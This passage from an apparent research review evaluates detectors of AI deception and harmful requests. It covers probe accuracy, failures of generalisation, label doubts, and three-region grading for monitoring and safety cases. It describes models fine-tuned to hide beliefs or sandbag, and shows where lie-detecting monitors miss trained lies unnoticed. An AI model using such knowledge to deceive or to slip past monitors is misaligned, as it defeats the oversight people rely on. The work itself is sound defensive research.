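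Two papers drop Harding's misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, so a claim about one task does not carry over to others.

### Approximating the change in output

A defender of rough sets could reply that the researcher could replace the concept "is a lie" with the set of texts on which ablating the feature changes the model's answer. The researcher would run the ablation on every text, label each text by whether the answer changed, and calculate the approximations as usual.

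The 800 statements give an example. The counts of 86 and 4 are real, and the rest of this table is invented.

| Original answer | Activation of the ablated features | Statements | Answers that change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Strong | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| True | Moderate | 100 | 26 | 0.26 |
| True | Weak | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Any | 400 | 4 | 0.01 |

The ordinary effect size is the share of answers that change, 90/800 or 11%. If the concept is "the answer changes to False", the lower approximation is the 60 statements in the first row and the upper approximation adds the 100 in the second, so the accuracy is 60/160, or 0.375. If the 86 changes were instead spread evenly over the three levels, the effect size would still be 11% but the accuracy would be 0. The approximations therefore identify one kind of statement on which the ablation always works and another on which it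 never does, and a researcher can check both patterns on new statements.

Treating each direction of change as its own concept also helps when effects cancel. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes opposite to the intended one. If a feature raised the probability of an answer on half the texts and lowered it equally on the rest, the average effect would be zero. Approximations could still show two clear effects if the table had a column separating the two halves.

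But the last column of the example already contains all of this. Its entries are rough memberships, and they are also ordinary effect sizes calculated for each group. They improve on a single average, but anyone who breaks down the effect by group gets the same improvement without rough sets.

The scores can also be badly misleading. In the earlier example of two features that fire on the same 100 lies, ablating the first might change 90 answers and ablating the second might change none. For the first feature, the firing block is mixed and the 900 silent texts are settled, so the dependency degree is 0.9. For the second, every text is settled, so the dependency degree is 1. The second feature gets the better score even though the model doesn't use it, because the dependency degree measures how predictable an effect is, regardless of its size.

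Most of the first feature's score is also automatic. Where a feature is inactive, *z*ᵢ is zero, so ablation subtracts nothing and the output can't change. Any feature that fires on 1% of texts would therefore have a dependency degree of at least 0.99. Counting only the texts on which the feature fires removes this effect and lowers the first feature's score to 0. The second feature's score is still 1, so any report has to give the share of changed answers first.

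The researcher must also decide how large a change in the model's output must be to count as evidence that the model uses the feature. Guo and colleagues ablated features while the model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, while removing the feature that their observational method had ranked first barely changed that probability. A researcher who counted only changes above 0.1 would classify both features as unused.

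Labeling a text requires running the ablation on it, so the approximations are useful mainly for predicting the ablation's effect on new texts. The model's gradient would be a strong alternative for this. It describes how the output responds to a very small change in the activations, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17–35% for linear probes.

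## Tests of detectors for deception and harmful requests

A detector for a model's lies should be judged by how often it is wrong and whether that error rate holds for lies its builders never tested. Its users don't need to know whether the model itself uses the feature the detector relies on. In recent results, the error rates of deception detectors have held up poorly on untested lies.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

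In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on two sets of lies. In the first set, open models answered trivia questions under a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Of these prompts, 64 encouraged honesty and 64 encouraged lying. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The second set came from 13 models they had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman or a habit of underperforming on maths questions in English. These models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could discard any lie where the reasoning gave no clear sign that the model knew the truth.

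One of the detectors is a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained it on a model's activations for simple facts, under prompts that called for either honesty or deception. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens, and the cut-off is set so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests exceed it. A second probe, called Did-You-Lie, uses the activations when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to each of 50 unrelated questions that follow the reply.

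The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest replies that it passes, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is another name for AUC.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
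| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning as well as the reply, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues say this is partly because they had kept only lies that were evident from the reasoning.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe failed in two ways on trained lies. It ranked lies above honest replies less often, which lowered its AUROC, and its cut-off was in the wrong place. AUROC can't show the second failure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Let *J* be the largest amount by which recall exceeds the false alarm rate at any cut-off. AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.75 requires a *J* of at least 0.29. Balanced accuracy at the best cut-off is (1 + *J*)/2, which is then at least 0.65. If we treat the medians as describing one model, the probe's balanced accuracy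 was 0.52 but could have been 0.65 or more with a better cut-off.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe was still near chance when the researchers put the hidden belief about the user's gender in a system prompt instead of training it in, so training was not the only cause of the poor results. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop in accuracy.

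### Recall at a 1% false alarm rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the cut-off from pooled scores of individual tokens instead of one average score per reply. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

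We need a base rate to turn these rates into regions. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 replies are lies. The probe fires on 732 lies and 990 honest replies, so its precision is 0.43. It is silent on the other 98,278 replies, of which 268 (0.27%) are lies. The rule from the example of cost-based thresholds was to flag a block if at least 90% of it has the concept, clear it if at most 0.1% does, and otherwise refer it to a person. Under that rule, the replies on which the probe fires and those on which it is silent all go to a person.

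The firing block qualifies for flagging only if at least 11% of all replies are lies, and the silent block qualifies for clearing only if fewer than 0.4% are. No base rate meets both conditions, so this cut-off can't both flag and clear replies, even though its recall is 73% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Three regions for one probe

A second cut-off allows three blocks. The published figures don't include the number of replies at each score, so this calculation assumes that the scores of lies and of honest replies each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and that honest replies score the same in both tests. Given the AUROCs, the two curves are 1.90 standard deviations apart for prompted lies and 0.95 for trained ones. The upper cut-off is the score that 1% of honest replies exceed, and the lower one is the score that 95% of prompted lies exceed. As before, 1,000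 of the 100,000 replies are lies.

| Score | Replies, if lies are prompted | Of which lies | Replies, if lies are trained | Of which lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,324 | 334 (25%) | 1,075 | 85 (7.9%) |
| Middle | 39,306 | 616 (1.6%) | 39,364 | 674 (1.7%) |
| Low | 59,370 | 50 (0.08%) | 59,561 | 241 (0.40%) |

The same rule gives these regions:

| Test set | Flag | Refer to a person | Clear | AUROC | Precision and recall of the high scores |
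|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies | 0 | 40,630 | 59,370 | 0.91 | 0.25 and 0.33 |
| Trained lies | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 and 0.09 |

With prompted lies, the probe can clear 59% of replies but can't flag any, so it can reduce the number of replies that people have to read. An AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show this, and the precision and recall of the high scores make the probe look nearly worthless. With trained lies, the probe can no longer clear any replies. A developer with labelled examples of trained lies could lower the second cut-off so that the probe clears some again, but only about 6%.

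If half of the replies were lies, 97% of the high-scoring replies in the prompted case would be lies, enough to flag them, and 8% of the low-scoring replies would be lies, too many to clear them. In the trained case, 89% of the high-scoring replies would be lies, just short of the 90% needed to flag them. Changing the test set would therefore empty the flag region instead of the clear one.

Someone running this monitor without labels would notice little change. At a base rate of 1%, the number of low-scoring replies rises from 59,370 to 59,561, while the number of lies among them rises almost fivefold. Honest replies mostly determine the size of each region, so a stable number of referrals is not evidence that the monitor still works.

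The assumption about the curves may make the table understate the drop. Under it, the best possible balanced accuracy on prompted lies is 0.83, slightly below the 0.85 that Cooney and colleagues measured. The actual scores would make the assumption unnecessary, and researchers who publish a detector could easily report counts for five or ten score bands.

### From instructed lies to other kinds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a larger drop without fine-tuning the models they tested. They trained small neural networks as probes on four language models. In the training data, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new statements in this format, but 0.67 on three other kinds of lie.

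In one of these, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who states a harmful purpose. In another, it gives such a user a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The third is a game in which the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The probes did best on the game, where system prompts can also tell the model to lie. They were close to chance on the changed answers, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47 on two of the models.

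The boundary can be empty in the first test and include everything in the second. Suppose that half of the replies are lies and that scores follow the same kind of curves as before. At an AUROC of 0.99, with a single cut-off midway between the curves for lies and honest replies, the firing block is 95% lies and the silent block is 5% lies, so the probe settles every reply under tolerant thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. At an AUROC of 0.67, with the same cut-off and the same scores for honest replies, the probe fires on only 15% of lies. The firing block is then 75% lies and the silent block 47%. Both figures fall between the thresholds, so every reply is undecided.

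When Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on more instructed lies, using up to 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC kept rising on instructed lies but fell slightly on average on the other kinds. They suggest that the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

A different type of detector shows the same pattern. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether they had lied in a transcript. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC on other kinds was only 0.70 to 0.75. The detectors transferred best between similar situations. A detector trained on models denying an ability also caught models that deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies did not catch lies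 told while playing a role.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of deception share a signal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the three best for only eight types, and many different probes detected types such as hoaxes and forgery well. *Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A probe built on one family of models detected deception in two others, and the signal also carried over to different prompt formats and languages. But the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies were told on instruction. These results are compatible with the drop that Goyal and colleagues found, because *Rift* varied the model and the wording, while they varied the situation that leads the model to lie.

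A rough-set grade should therefore give the regions separately for each kind of lie. A score band would count as clear only if it met the threshold for every kind tested. Pooling the kinds could hide a failure, since a band with very few instructed lies could still contain most of the lies of a rarer kind. This rule still can't cover kinds of lie that are missing from the test.

### When the label itself is in doubt

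All these figures depend on the replies labelled as lies actually being lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and give three reasons why an apparent example may not qualify.

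- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** A stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned only a response to the name.
- **The model may be playing a part.** One common test casts it as a trading bot that makes an illegal trade and then has to report to its manager. It may treat this as fiction, in which case it isn't trying to deceive the real user.
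- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

They also examined an early version of a test in which a user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon. The model Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was deliberate. The answer was false, but a model that immediately admits this is probably not trying to deceive anyone.

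These doubts affect a large share of the data. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies by whether a model contradicted an answer it had given under neutral conditions. When another language model with full information reviewed the labels, about 25% of them changed. In one category, in which models judge messages more favourably when told they wrote them, 46% of labels were unstable.

Some experiments avoid the problem by discarding the doubtful cases. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a language model labelled each reply honest, ambiguous or deceptive. It removes the ambiguous replies, which is reasonable for comparing probes, but a monitor in use has to handle them too. Like texts on which human raters disagree, they are better kept in a separate row that reports how many the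 detector flags, clears and refers.

Cooney and colleagues point out a further problem, which has no such remedy, that test sets contain only lies that some method can expose. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes the opposite of its claim, which is itself a form of lie detection. If the lies in test sets are also easier for other detectors to catch, the share of lies in a clear region will be higher in practice than in any test. The lies that Cooney and colleagues trained models to tell are also still staged, since the researchers chose what each model should hide and wrote the instructions behind the training data.

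### Harmful requests

Detectors of harmful requests have done much better on test data that differ from their training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with SAE features on the model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained, so a detector couldn't succeed by spotting alarming words. A further 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used different disguises and harmless tasks.

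The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary test prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. Even this small drop could ruin a strict grade. If half of the 3,850 prompts were harmful, two harmful prompts that scored below every harmless one would be enough to cause the drop. Any group of prompts below a single cut-off would then include a harmful one, so a strict rule could not clear any prompts as harmless.

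The labels probably explain part of the contrast with deception. People can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but to label a statement a lie, they also need to know what the model believes. But this is only one experiment, and the deception probes also looked nearly perfect until someone tested them on a different kind of lie.

The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training prompts. Probes that combined about 20 features separated these almost perfectly and also succeeded on ordinary test prompts, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

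Some of the information was missing from the SAE. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on the real activations, by 0.002 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. A table of SAE features can therefore leave some prompts undecided even when the model's own activations contain enough information to classify them, and a test on familiar data may barely show this.

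The features helped find a fault in the data. In an early version, only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. In a rough-set table, the prompts with question marks would have formed a pure block, and the boundary would have shrunk for a reason unrelated to harm. The researchers removed such differences before their final tests, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues report that simple methods without SAEs find such faults about as well.

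### Safety cases and monitoring

Evaluators and developers would use different parts of a three-region grade. An evaluator writing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) mainly needs the clear region. Cooney and colleagues sketch an argument that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. It depends on the detector's miss rate and on assumptions about how well that rate carries over to real use.

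The Goldowsky-Dill probe shows how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model has such a goal and would lie about it. The model denies having the goal, and the probe gives the denial a low score. If the miss rate is 5%, as it was for prompted lies in the three-region example, the probability falls to 2%, which supports the claim. If the miss rate is 24%, as it was for trained lies, the probability falls only to 9%, which is too high to support the claim. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, but may still be useful alongside other tools.

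Outside evaluators may also lack access to activations. On instructed lies, Goyal and colleagues found that 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave a higher AUROC (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.90), and that adding more layers helped little. But when a model lied by changing its answer for a user with a harmful purpose, the probes did better with only a summary of the model's word probabilities than with activations. An evaluator therefore can't rely much on a grade from one kind of lie, even to decide how much access to ask for.

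A developer choosing what to monitor can accept a large middle region if review takes little effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review, which correspond roughly to flagging and referring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a system in which activation probes are the first layer, followed by automated reviewers and then a human response. In a system like this, referred cases can go to another model for a closer look, so a probe that flags nothing but clears half of the traffic could still save a great deal of work. The developer needs to know how many cases would be referred at a realistic base rate, and what share of each kind of lie would end up in the clear region.

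These uses are becoming more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work more on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.
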